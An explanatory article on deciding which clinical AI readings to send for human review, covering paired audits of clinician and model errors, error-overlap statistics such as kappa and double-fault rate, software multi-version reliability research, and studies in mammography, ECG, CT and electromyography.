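# Routing cases to human oversight when people and models rely on different evidence

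## What human review of AI decisions is meant to catch

Human oversight of an AI system means that people check some or all of its decisions and can overrule them. In medicine and forensic work, those decisions are often readings of evidence, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or whether two images come from the same source. People can seldom check every reading, so someone has to choose which ones they look at. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) point out in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that guidance on clinical AI regularly calls for human oversight but rarely specifies where to place it. One proposal is to use the differences between people and models to decide. If the two rely on different evidence, they may make mistakes on different cases, and a rule could then send people the cases where they would correct the model's mistakes.

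The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a rule for reading screening mammograms, designed by Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands and colleagues. An AI model estimates the probability of cancer in every exam and how uncertain that probability is. If the uncertainty is low and the probability is below a threshold, the exam counts as normal and no radiologist reads it. If the uncertainty is low and the probability is above the threshold, the screening programme recalls the woman for further tests. Two radiologists read every other exam. On past Dutch exams, the rule would have cut the radiologists' reading by 38% without changing the rates of cancer detection and recall.

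Three of those exams show how the rule would have caught some of the model's errors and missed others. The model scored a 67-year-old woman's exam at 40 and a 63-year-old's at 44, too low for recall, although both had cancer. Both exams also had high uncertainty (0.86 and 0.98), so the rule would have sent them to radiologists, who had recalled both women. The model scored a 52-year-old woman's exam at 30 with an uncertainty of 0.57, low enough to count as certain. The rule would not have recalled her, although she had ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer that has not spread beyond the milk ducts.

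Radiologists could read every mammogram, and in most European countries two of them do, according to *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, Yao and Chae (2026) write that screening volumes rise as programmes widen the eligible ages, that breast radiologists are scarce in many regions, and that a second reader doubles the labour when the vast majority of exams are negative. The Dutch data contained 366 cancers in 41,469 exams, about one in 113.

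The shortage extends beyond breast screening. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* reported a 32% shortfall of consultant radiologists in the United Kingdom. Over five years, complex imaging had grown by 5.9% a year, while the workforce that interprets it had grown by 3.9%. Three-quarters of departments used AI, but of those that used it to help interpret images, nearly three-quarters reported no effect on their workload. We would expect this wherever a radiologist still reads every scan.

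People may want human review for reasons other than accuracy. Verboom noted that most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and the law imposes its own duties. Catching errors is a narrower aim that researchers can measure.

### Cues, private information and the reference standard

A cue is a piece of evidence in or around a case that a person or a model uses to reach an answer, such as a cluster of calcium specks on a mammogram or a change since the last exam. Cue divergence is the degree to which a person and a model rely on different cues or weight the same cues differently. For example, radiologists avoid some false alarms by comparing a mammogram with earlier ones, but the model in *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography* (2025) analyses each exam without the earlier ones.

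Private information is evidence the person has that is missing from the model's input. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the emergency room, where a physician must decide whether to admit a patient with bleeding in the gut. A standard risk score, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, combines nine facts: two blood values, blood pressure, pulse, heart failure, liver disease, black stools, fainting and sex. The score leaves out blood thinners, which raise the risk of severe bleeding. The patient's electronic record may not mention them either, but the physician can ask the patient about them.

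Alur and colleagues illustrate this with a simple formula. Suppose the outcome is Y = X + U + noise, where X is the recorded facts and U is the physician's private information. The model receives only X but makes full use of it. The physician has both but registers only whether each is positive or negative. Under some distributions of X and U, the model will be much more accurate than the physician. The physician's answer still contains information about U that no model trained on X alone could supply, so comparing average accuracy cannot settle whether the physician has anything to add.

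Information that a human has and a model lacks helps only if it is relevant to the correct decision. Alur and colleagues cite a study in which judges gave longer juvenile sentences after unexpected losses by Louisiana State University's football team. The judges had information about the games that a sentencing model would not have had, but it only added noise to their decisions.

Some of this evidence is private only for now. Engineers can add earlier mammograms to a model's input, and Yao and Chae describe a Norwegian study that tested a model with and without them. It is much harder to encode what a physician learns by examining the patient, an example from *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024).

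To establish whether the person or the model was right, researchers need a reference standard that does not depend on either, such as a biopsy result. This standard is often weaker for negatives than for positives. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* counted an exam as positive if tissue analysis confirmed cancer, and as negative if doctors found no malignancy or recommended no further work-up. A cancer that neither the radiologists nor the model suspected can therefore be counted as a correct negative, at least until symptoms appear. The Dutch data included 34 interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, and tracking such cancers reveals some of these errors.

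### The four outcomes for a case

Scoring a person and a model against the reference standard sorts each case into one of four groups. Amoei and colleagues recommend that the clinician record a diagnosis before seeing the model's output, that evaluators then run a locked version of the model on the same information, and that they score both only afterward. A clinician who has seen the model's answer can no longer show what a person would have decided alone.

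The table uses Amoei and colleagues' invented example of an audit of 1,000 cases. The fourth column assumes that the reviewer answers as they would have alone.

| Outcome | Model | Person alone | Effect of sending the case to a person | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | Right | Right | Costs time | 845 |
| Model-only error | Wrong | Right | Corrects the model | 60 |
| Person-only error | Right | Wrong | Replaces a right answer with a wrong one | 80 |
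| Shared error | Wrong | Wrong | Costs time and leaves an error | 15 |

Human review is meant to catch the 60 model-only errors. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) call such cases "broken leg" cases, a term from the psychologist Paul Meehl. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts a man's weekly trip to the cinema but doesn't account for the leg he has just broken.

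In the example, the model alone makes 75 errors and the person alone makes 95. Sending every case to the person would correct the 60 errors that only the model makes but introduce the 80 that only the person makes, a net increase of 20. The value of a selective rule is the number of model-only errors minus the number of person-only errors among the cases it sends to people. A rule that mostly sends the wrong cases can make the system less accurate than the model alone.

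The upper limit is an oracle router, a hypothetical rule that picks the correct answer whenever the person or the model has it. It would leave only the 15 shared errors. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) calls the share of model-only errors the "opportunity" and the share of person-only errors the "risk", and shows that the oracle's gain over the better of the two sources equals the smaller share. Both sources get the 845 easy cases right. The person also gets 60 right that the model misses, and the model gets 80 right that the person misses. The oracle gets all 140 right, so it beats the model by 60 cases, or six percentage points. If either source erred only where the other did too, the gain would be zero.

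Which group a case belongs to depends on which person the model is compared with. Of the two radiologists who first read the 52-year-old woman's exam, one scored it as normal and the other as suspicious, and arbitration then led to her recall. The model's miss is a shared error if compared with the radiologist who scored the exam as normal, but a model-only error if compared with the other radiologist or the full procedure. The counts also treat all errors alike, though a missed cancer and a needless recall do very different harm, so Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to set a separate, stricter limit on shared errors in cases where serious harm could follow.

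### Routing and arbitration

A routing rule determines whether the model's answer stands or a person reviews the case. It saves human time only if it is applied before anyone looks at the case. The Dutch rule works this way, and so did the one in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), a Spanish trial. Exams that the model rated as low risk were counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with the model's support.

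In arbitration, every reader examines the case before someone settles the disagreements. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes how German breast screening does this with people alone. Two radiologists read each exam independently, and if either finds it suspicious, they confer with a head radiologist. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* added a model to a similar procedure. Two radiologists and the software analysed every exam, and any exam the software gave a risk score of 10 was also discussed at the consensus meeting. This may catch cancers that both radiologists missed, but it does not reduce the initial reading they have to do.

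The systematic review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* lists three ways to use a model in double reading: as an independent reader that replaces the second radiologist, as triage, or as an overlay of marks on images that both radiologists still read. Only triage can leave an exam with no human reader.

Arbitration, unlike routing, can use disagreement between the person and the model to find errors. When they answer a yes-or-no question differently, exactly one of them is wrong, so the case needs another look. Campagner and colleagues worked out when the combination is more accurate than either alone, assuming the final answer follows the person and the model whenever they agree. This happens if and only if the model is wrong in more than half of the disagreements decided in the person's favor, and the person is wrong in more than half of those decided in the model's favor.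 Arbitration cannot catch errors that the two share, because those produce no disagreement.

A routing rule is applied before a person has answered, so it has to predict, from the case and the model's output, what the person would say and whether they would be right. Some experiments don't keep to this restriction. Shi and colleagues collected human and model answers to every question, then tested rules for choosing between them. One rule picked the answer with the higher confidence, which requires the person to have answered already. Another chose the human answer whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold, and a working system could apply that rule before anyone had reviewed the case.

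### What has to hold for the idea to work

Routing by cue divergence depends on four conditions:

1. The person and the model rely on different cues.
2. Their errors therefore fall on different cases.
3. A rule can recognise those cases before anyone knows the truth.
4. The reviewer still gets them right when they arrive.

People and models may rely on more similar cues than the contrast between a brain and a computer suggests. Amoei and colleagues point out that a large language model, trained mostly on text that people wrote, may learn the same shortcuts that mislead clinicians. Errors can also differ when the cues are the same, as when a tired radiologist misses something they would have seen in the morning. A routing rule that uses only the scan cannot predict such a lapse.

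A person and a model that rely on different cues can still get the same cases wrong. An ambiguous scan, for example, may mislead the radiologist for one reason and the model for another. Amoei and colleagues recall a 1980s experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together substantially more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder no matter who or what handles them. Determining whether a particular clinician and model share more errors than chance would produce requires paired records of the same cases.

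Even when people and the model make errors on different cases, a rule may be unable to identify those cases. For example, the radiologists' procedure caught the 52-year-old woman's cancer, but the model missed it and the uncertainty score did not flag her exam. Uncertainty is also an incomplete guide in principle, because it flags cases that the model may get wrong, while the rule must find cases that the model gets wrong and a person gets right. A blurred image can raise the score and make the exam hard for the radiologist to read too. The problem is worse when people have information that the rule lacks. If physicians outdo a risk score on patients who take blood thinners, the rule should send them those patients, but its data do not record who takes the drug. It would have to guess from facts associated with the drug, such as age or a heart condition.

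The last condition concerns what the reviewer sees. The four outcomes describe people working alone, but a hospital reviewer may see the model's answer first. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer when one's own judgement or the evidence should have overruled it, can then lead the reviewer to accept an error they would have corrected alone. Shi and colleagues found that people with a model's assistance corrected fewer of its errors than people without it. The reviewer may also lack the cue that made a person worth consulting. A physician at the bedside can ask about blood thinners, but a colleague who sees only the patient's chart has little more information than the model had.

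## Measuring whether a person and a model fail on the same cases

A hospital may know how often its clinicians are wrong and how often a model is wrong without knowing how often both are wrong about the same patient. Suppose the clinicians and two candidate models each get 90% of cases right. The first model fails on exactly the cases the clinicians get wrong, so the clinicians cannot correct any of its errors. The second fails only on cases the clinicians get right, so they could correct all of its errors. Because accuracy figures do not distinguish the two models, Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital run a paired audit on its own cases before adopting a model.

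### The paired audit

As described earlier, the clinician in the audit answers first, without the model. A locked model, which nobody may change during the audit, works from the same information, and evaluators score both afterward. The hospital chooses its reference standard and sets its thresholds for going ahead before anyone sees a result.

The model must not receive the clinician's answer either, because a language model may repeat it. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial. The model reproduced all the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered after the clinician, but in 3% when it answered first.

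Giving the clinician and the model the same information is difficult if the clinician has examined the patient. The hospital can ask clinicians to work from the written record instead. The audit then leaves out whatever they would have learned at the bedside, so it may understate how many of the model's errors they would correct.

Overlap may be high for one group of patients and low for another, so Amoei and colleagues ask hospitals to report the counts separately by type of case. A hospital could then use the model only where the overlap is low. Amoei and colleagues also ask for a second round in which clinicians work with the model, because the first round shows only what the clinicians and the model could each have caught. As far as they know, no hospital has published these four counts for unaided clinicians and a locked language model on its own cases.

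### Overlap statistics

In the invented audit described earlier, the clinician is wrong in 9.5% of the 1,000 cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71% of cases, or about seven. In the audit, both are wrong in fifteen cases, 2.1 times as many as independence would predict.

Researchers summarise such counts in several ways. In the table, h is the share of cases the person gets wrong, m is the share the model gets wrong, and d is the share both get wrong.

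| Statistic | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Double-fault rate | d | 0.015 |
| Ratio to independence | d / hm | 2.1 |
| Error covariance | d − hm | 0.0079 |
| Phi | (d − hm) / √(h(1 − h)m(1 − m)) | 0.10 |
| Error consistency (Cohen's kappa) | 2(d − hm) / (h + m − 2hm) | 0.10 |

Error covariance, phi and kappa all depend on d − hm, so they are positive only when errors overlap more than chance would produce, but they can give very different impressions of how much. In this example, a phi as small as 0.10 means that joint failures are twice as common as under independence, because errors are rare. If the clinician and the model were each wrong half the time, the same phi would raise joint failures only from 25% of cases to 27.5%. A hospital that reports phi or kappa should also report the double-fault rate.

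The ratio can mislead in the other direction, because "twice as many joint failures" may suggest that human review is useless. The clinician is right in 60 of the 75 cases that the model gets wrong, or 80%. If their errors were independent, the clinician would be right in 90.5% of them, or about 68 cases. The extra overlap therefore means about eight fewer possible corrections per thousand cases. This matters a great deal to a hospital that has multiplied the two error rates and told its board that both will fail in only 0.7% of cases. It matters less to a hospital looking for cases worth sending to a person, because there are still 60 model errors that the clinician would get right.

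All these statistics use only whether each answer was right or wrong. When there are many possible diagnoses, the person and the model may both be wrong but give different diagnoses. The hospital would then see a disagreement, which it would not see if both gave the same wrong diagnosis. An audit of diagnoses should count these two kinds of shared error separately.

### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency in 2020 to find out whether image-recognition networks use the same strategies as people. Accuracy could not answer this, since two systems can reach the same score in different ways. They took the share of images on which two observers were both right or both wrong and subtracted the share that independent observers with the same accuracies would produce. They then divided the result by the largest value it could have taken:

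kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the audit example, the clinician and the model are both right or both wrong in 86.0% of cases, compared with the 84.4% expected if their errors were independent. The excess is 1.6 percentage points out of a possible 15.6, which gives a kappa of 0.10.

In their experiments, people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car or dog. On line drawings, the average kappa was 0.32 between two people and 0.48 between two networks, but close to zero between a person and a network. On silhouettes, it was 0.48 between people and 0.67 between networks, and the more accurate networks came somewhat closer to people. Networks with different designs often failed on the same images. The highest kappa of all, 0.79, was between two networks from different families, one with 121 layers and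 the other with 18.

Kappa between two people is a useful baseline. Two people looking at the same drawing presumably rely on much the same cues, yet their kappa is far below 1. Momentary lapses lower kappa even if both observers use the same strategy. A low kappa between a clinician and a model is therefore weak evidence that they rely on different cues. Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy, so a high kappa does not establish that the clinician and model share one.

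Kappa also depends on how closely the two accuracies match, as *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) explains. It can reach 1 only if both observers fail on exactly the same cases, which is impossible if one fails more often. Suppose a person is wrong in 5% of cases and a model in 25%, including every case the person gets wrong. The overlap is then as large as it can be, and the model cannot catch any of the person's mistakes, but kappa is only 0.27.

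Kappa also cannot be strongly negative when a person and a model both rarely err, however well they complement each other. In the audit example, it would be −0.09 if the clinician and the model never failed together, and 0.87 if the model failed only where the clinician did.

Klein and colleagues offer a more intuitive reading of kappa as a copying probability. Imagine that on each case, the second reader copies the first reader's result (right or wrong) with probability p, and otherwise succeeds or fails independently. If the two are equally accurate, kappa equals p. If they are not, kappa is p multiplied by a factor that depends on both error rates:

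kappa = p × 2h(1 − h) / (h + m − 2hm)

Here h is the error rate of the reader being copied. In the audit example, the overlap is what we would see if the model copied 9% of the clinician's results, or if the clinician copied 11% of the model's. These percentages only restate the overlap in more familiar terms, since unaided readers in an audit don't copy each other.

The factor equals 1 if the reader being copied is right exactly half the time. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend testing models on images that people get right about half the time, so that differences in the models' accuracy do not distort the comparison. As a more general rule, they suggest aiming for accuracies of around 75% and no higher than 90%. Unlike a laboratory, a hospital auditing its own patients cannot choose its images to achieve this, and both readers in the example are right in more than 90% of cases.

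When readers are highly accurate, one of them may make no errors in a small sample, and kappa is then zero whatever the other reader does. Klein and colleagues found in simulations that such samples pull the average estimate below the true value. A small audit of two accurate readers will therefore tend to make them look more independent than they are.

### How many cases an audit needs

Earlier studies often reported kappa without a measure of uncertainty. Klein and colleagues estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They draw cases at random, with replacement, from the original sample to make a new sample of the same size, keeping the two readers' results for each case together. They compute kappa for the new sample, then repeat this many times. The middle 95% of the kappa values form the confidence interval.

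These intervals are wide. In simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, the interval still spanned about 0.2 at 400 cases, roughly the gap between people and machines that an earlier benchmark had reported. Klein and colleagues suggest at least 1,000 cases per reader. Their reanalysis of the earlier benchmark, which compared 52 networks with people, supported its main conclusion that people's errors were more consistent with one another's than with those of the networks. The ranking of the networks was much less certain, because each network's interval overlapped its neighbour's.

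For the audit example, the standard large-sample formula gives a 95% interval for kappa of about 0.02 to 0.18. With 1,000 cases, the hospital would know that errors overlap more than chance predicts, but only roughly how much more.

Amoei and colleagues base their decision on the double-fault rate. They suggest, for example, that a hospital should reject a model if both readers fail together more than 1.2 times as often as independence predicts. Here that threshold is 0.86% of cases. The observed rate is 1.5%, with a 95% interval from 0.9% to 2.5%. The whole interval is above the threshold, so the model is rejected. If the interval had included the threshold, the hospital would have had to assess more cases or restrict where it used the model.

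This test is very hard to pass. Amoei and colleagues calculate that, at these error rates, a clinician and a model with independent errors would pass in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases. The whole interval has to lie below 0.86%, so an audit of this size can include at most two shared errors, but an independent pair would be expected to make seven. With 20,000 cases, the pair would be expected to make about 142 shared errors and could make about 145 and still pass, so they would pass 60% of the time. By the same calculation, an independent pair would need roughly 40,000 cases to pass nine times out of ten.

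Failing a 1,000-case audit is therefore almost no evidence against a model, because a model with ideal errors would nearly always fail too. A hospital that can assess only 1,000 cases would learn more by testing whether the double-fault rate, the share of cases that both the person and the model get wrong, is below a set limit. If the hospital could tolerate joint failures in 3% of cases, for example, the audit would be large enough to show that this pair stays below that limit. This would not show that the errors are independent, but joint failures harm patients whether or not they happen more often than expected by chance.

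Measuring shared errors in cases where rare, serious harm is at stake requires far larger samples. If about 1% of cases are this serious, an audit of 1,000 will contain about ten of them. Amoei and colleagues describe this as a minimum for detecting such events, not a basis for precise estimates. If the clinician and the model failed independently on these ten cases at their usual rates, the expected number of shared errors would be 0.07. The hospital would almost certainly see none, and would probably still see none if the expected number were five times as high. With no shared errors in ten cases, the 95% interval for the double-fault rate extends to 28%. An audit of this size therefore cannot check the stricter limit that Amoei and colleagues want for serious cases. Collecting 20,000 serious cases would require a sample of two million cases overall.

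Serious cases are rare, so researchers usually add more of them to a trial. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, describe a trial of a computer aid for reading mammograms that used a much higher proportion of cancers than the less than 1% found in screening. This kept the trial reasonably short, but they warn that it may have changed how the readers performed. Radiologists may search differently when they see a cancer every few exams rather than every few days. Cancers from a hospital's archive are also mostly ones that somebody found, so the sample will contain too few of those that everyone missed.

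### Why separate readers fail together

Software engineers have faced the same problem. Some safety-critical systems run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, and act on the majority's answer. The argument for this design assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

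Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another, and accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a 28th, called the gold program.

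Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255, and on two tests eight programs failed at once. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so chance could not explain it. A shared education did not explain it either, since the preliminary analysis found that all of the shared faults involved programs from both universities.

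About half of the faults involved two or more programs, but programs with the same fault did not always fail on the same tests. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is false in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one of them fail on only eight tests. Amoei and colleagues make a similar point about clinicians and language models. Both can "anchor" on early information, but this does not show whether they do so on the same patients.

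Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why separately written programs should be expected to fail together. They gave each input a difficulty, θ, equal to the share of programmers whose program would fail on it. Two programs written separately both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives:

probability that both fail = (average θ)² + variance of θ

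If failures were independent, the joint failure rate would equal the first term alone. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, and otherwise it adds joint failures. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition, each coin has a 0.4 chance of landing tails, and under the other, each has a 0.6 chance. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25. Neither coin affects the other, but seeing one land tails makes the second condition more likely, which makes the other coin more likely to land tails too.

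The same mechanism could produce all of the overlap in the audit example. Suppose one case in ten is hard. The clinician gets 41% of the hard cases and 6% of the others wrong, the model gets 30% and 5% wrong, and their errors are independent within each group. Across 1,000 cases, the clinician will be wrong in 9.5%, the model in 7.5%, and both in 15 cases, which are the same figures as in the example. About 12 of those 15 cases will be hard. An audit that separated hard cases from easy ones would find no excess overlap in either group.

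If the hospital routed the 100 hard cases to the clinician, the clinician would correct about 18 of the model's errors but introduce about 29 new ones. The total number of errors would rise because the clinician does worse than the model on these cases, even though the model also does poorly on them.

Eckhardt and Lee assume that every program comes from the same population of programmers, so an input has one difficulty for all of them. A person and a model are more like programs written by different methods. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, describe a later model by Littlewood and Miller for this situation. Each input has one difficulty for method A and another for method B, and the variance becomes a covariance:

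probability that both fail = (average θ for A) × (average θ for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

If the cases that are hard for people tend to be easy for the model, the covariance is negative, and people and the model fail together less often than independence predicts. This is the most favourable situation for routing by cue divergence. Littlewood and colleagues warn, though, that nobody could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system, so it has to be measured. If the person and the model work separately on each case, the error covariance from a paired audit estimates this covariance.

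Strigini and colleagues applied this formula to a radiologist and a computer aid that marks suspicious features on mammograms. The probability that both miss a cancer's features is the product of their miss rates plus the covariance. Strigini and colleagues doubted that anyone could estimate the covariance in practice. Radiologists do not consciously separate noticing a feature from judging it, so an experimenter cannot tell which step failed. The aid's marks may also change how radiologists judge features they would have noticed anyway. A paired audit avoids both difficulties by scoring only final answers from unaided readers, but it does not show which step produces the overlap.

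The extra software versions were still useful despite their dependent errors. Littlewood and colleagues report that when Knight and Leveson grouped their programs into threes and took the majority answer, the groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. Some groups, however, were less reliable than some single programs. A second method's accuracy also matters, as well as how little its failures overlap with the first's. It may fail on very different inputs but be so much less accurate that two versions made by the better method would do better.

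### Errors in the reference standard

Every count in a paired audit depends on the reference standard, and a wrong reference answer affects the scoring of both the clinician and the model. If a question has two possible answers and both give the right one, a wrong reference answer causes both to be counted as wrong.

A few such mistakes can produce most of the overlap in the audit example. Suppose that a clinician and a model have the example's error rates and make independent errors, and that the reference answer is wrong in a random 1% of cases. In 1,000 cases, they truly share seven errors. Both get most cases right, so most of the ten wrong reference answers fall on those cases and make both look wrong. The hospital therefore counts about 15 shared errors and concludes that joint failures are 1.8 times as common as independence predicts, even though the errors are independent. Before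 rejecting a model, a hospital should have someone recheck the reference answers for the apparent shared errors, since there will be only a few.

Missing follow-up has the opposite effect, because it hides cancers that both readers missed. If eight of the 15 shared errors in the original example were such cancers, the hospital would count only seven. The ratio to independence would fall from 2.1 to 1.2, the suggested threshold, and the uncounted errors would be the most dangerous ones. To find them, the hospital would have to follow up a sample of the cases on which both readers said there was nothing wrong, since rechecking the apparent shared errors would not reveal them.

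Reference answers from a panel of clinicians introduce another bias, because the panel may make the same mistakes as the clinician in the audit. Suppose the panel repeats the clinician's mistake in a quarter of the 80 cases that only the clinician gets wrong. The evaluators will then score the clinician as right and the model as wrong in 20 cases where the reverse is true. They will count 80 model-only errors and 60 person-only errors, instead of 60 and 80. Sending every case to the clinician instead of the model would appear to remove 20 errors but would actually add 20. If developers also trained the model on labels from similar clinicians, all three may share some mistakes, and the audit will score those as correct.

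Knight and Leveson faced this problem with their gold program. They trusted it because it had already run on several million tests and they had reviewed its code in detail. They argued that a fault common to all 28 programs would only strengthen their conclusion, since it would add joint failures that they had not counted. Their argument does not cover a fault in the gold program alone, which would have made correct programs appear to fail together. They also criticised earlier experiments that had treated two programs as correct whenever they agreed, because this method cannot detect an error that both programs share. A hospital that checks a model only against its clinicians' own readings likewise cannot detect errors that the model and the clinicians share.

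## How far errors overlap in clinical signals and radiology

Several published comparisons of clinicians with AI models include enough detail to calculate how often both were wrong about the same patient. The rate ranges from zero in 57 heart recordings to almost a third in the mammograms of 454 women with breast cancer. This range partly reflects small samples, hard cases and different ways of counting errors, so it doesn't reliably show how differently people and models read the evidence.

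### Few shared errors in two small studies

Atrial flutter is an abnormally fast rhythm in the heart's upper chambers. In its most common form, the electrical signal circles through a strip of tissue called the cavotricuspid isthmus, and cardiologists can usually stop it by destroying tissue there with a catheter. Similar rhythms that arise elsewhere are harder and riskier to treat, so it helps to know which kind a patient has before the procedure. In *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram to distinguish cavotricuspid isthmus dependence*, Sau, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to distinguish the two kinds using an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. They tested it on 57 other patients, using as the reference standard an invasive study in which doctors had traced each rhythm with electrodes inside the heart.

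The network was right about 49 patients, and the consensus of nine heart-rhythm specialists was right about 46. Both were right about 38 patients, only the network was right about 11, and only the specialists were right about eight. They were never both wrong, so an oracle router, which always picks a correct answer if either gives one, would have made no errors.

The lack of shared errors is weak evidence that the network's and the specialists' errors complement each other. The network made eight errors and the specialists eleven, so if their errors were independent, they would share about 1.5 on average and none about one time in six. The 95% interval for the double-fault rate extends to 6%. A hospital would also normally ask one specialist, not nine, and individual specialists in the study were right 70% to 84% of the time. The network is now mainly of historical interest, since it learned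 from only 231 patients.

The specialists and the network also tended to make opposite errors. Ten of the specialists' eleven errors were cases of typical flutter that they took for another rhythm, while five of the network's eight were other rhythms that it classified as typical flutter. Opposite errors cannot fall on the same patient, because each patient has only one true diagnosis. Here too, low overlap is weak evidence of different cues, since two readers using the same cues could produce this pattern if one needed more evidence than the other before diagnosing flutter. Sau and colleagues also made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a recording that most affect a network's output. These mostly highlighted the activity of the upper chambers, which is also where cardiologists look.

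A study of rectal cancer showed the opposite pattern of overlap. Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multiphase CT-Based Integrated Deep Learning Framework for Rectal Cancer Detection*, compared a model with radiologists on CT scans of 46 patients. Both judged whether the tumour had grown through the muscle of the bowel wall, which helps doctors decide whether to treat it before surgery. Pathologists determined the correct answer by examining the removed tumour. The radiologists were right about 38 patients and the model about 37, and the two gave the same answer for 35.

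Tsai and colleagues report that 33 of those 35 shared answers were correct, but this is inconsistent with their own totals. The radiologists and the model gave 75 right answers between them. There were only two possible answers, so exactly one side was right in each of the 11 disagreements. The other 64 right answers must come from 32 patients about whom both were right, which leaves three about whom both were wrong. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be 1.6. Phi is about 0.21, but independent errors would still overlap on three or more patients about one time in six.

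The results of the ECG and CT studies differ in direction, but both are compatible with independent errors, and neither study is large enough to show more than that.

### Evidence that each side catches something

Needle electromyography records a muscle's electrical activity through a needle while the patient contracts the muscle. It helps doctors distinguish disease of the nerves (neuropathy) from disease of the muscle (myopathy). Neuropathy typically produces large, long signals from fewer active units of muscle fibres, and myopathy produces small, short signals from units that become active early.

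Yoo, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning outperforms physicians in myopathy and neuropathy classification*, trained and tested a model on 376 recordings from 57 patients at a hospital in Seoul. A third of the patients had myopathy, a third neuropathy and a third neither. Six physicians, each with experience of more than 1,000 such tests, classified the same recordings and patients. The comparison covered the 50 patients for whom all the physicians' answers were available. Median accuracy per patient was 0.70 for the model and 0.55 for the physicians, but the results differed greatly between the diseases.

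| True diagnosis | Model right | Physicians right |
|---|---|---|
| Myopathy | 81% | 46% |
| Neuropathy | 61% | 79% |
| Neither | 70% | 32% |

Average accuracy would rise from about 71% to 77% if the model handled every patient with myopathy and physicians handled every patient with neuropathy. Dividing patients this way would require already knowing who has neuropathy, which is what the test is meant to determine. A working rule could use the model's own diagnosis instead, but its success would then depend on how often physicians are right about patients whom the model calls neuropathic.

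The physicians' result on neuropathy may also overstate how well they recognized it. They diagnosed neuropathy in 64% of the patients who had neither disease, and the published percentages imply that their neuropathy diagnoses were right at most 60% of the time. Their tendency to diagnose neuropathy is understandable, because 48% of the hospital's own patients had it and only 0.8% had myopathy. The physicians also had no history, symptoms or other test results, which they would normally consider, so their errors in the clinic could involve quite different patients.

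Yoo and colleagues also looked for recordings on which the model and the physicians clearly disagreed. They compared the model's answers from nine separate training runs and counted the model as consistent if at least eight runs agreed. For the physicians, they required five of six to agree. The model was consistently right and the physicians consistently wrong on three recordings, and the reverse was true of ten.

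This may overstate how much the physicians had to offer the model relative to what it had to offer them, because the training runs tended to agree with one another even when they were wrong, whereas the physicians often disagreed and so seldom reached five votes for the same wrong answer. Over the full set of recordings, the model was more accurate. Yoo and colleagues do not report an error correlation, so the study shows that each side caught some of the other's errors but not whether they had more errors in common than chance would produce.

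One of the ten recordings shows how different cues might lead to a model-only error. It came from a patient with neuropathy, but the signals were small, as in myopathy, while few units were active, as in neuropathy. Most physicians diagnosed neuropathy, but nearly all the training runs gave myopathy. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the physicians considered both features, while the model may have focused on the small signals. The patient also seems to have contracted the muscle poorly, unlike the patients in the training data. This explanation is a guess made after the fact about a single recording.

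A much larger study has a different limitation, in that it could not count arrhythmias that both the model and the technicians missed. *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* (2025) compared a model with technicians on ECG recordings from 14,606 patients, averaging two weeks each. Panels of cardiologists then judged a sample of the events that the model or the technicians had identified. For every 1,000 patients, the model missed a critical arrhythmia in 3.2 and the technicians missed one in 44.3 patients. The model also raised more false alarms, at 12 per 1,000 days of recording compared with the technicians' five.

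These figures exclude shared misses. The researchers counted a patient as missed by one side only when the other side had found at least one episode. Patients whose arrhythmias both sides overlooked were never counted, so the number of shared misses is zero by design. The technicians also had help from another program in analysing the recordings.

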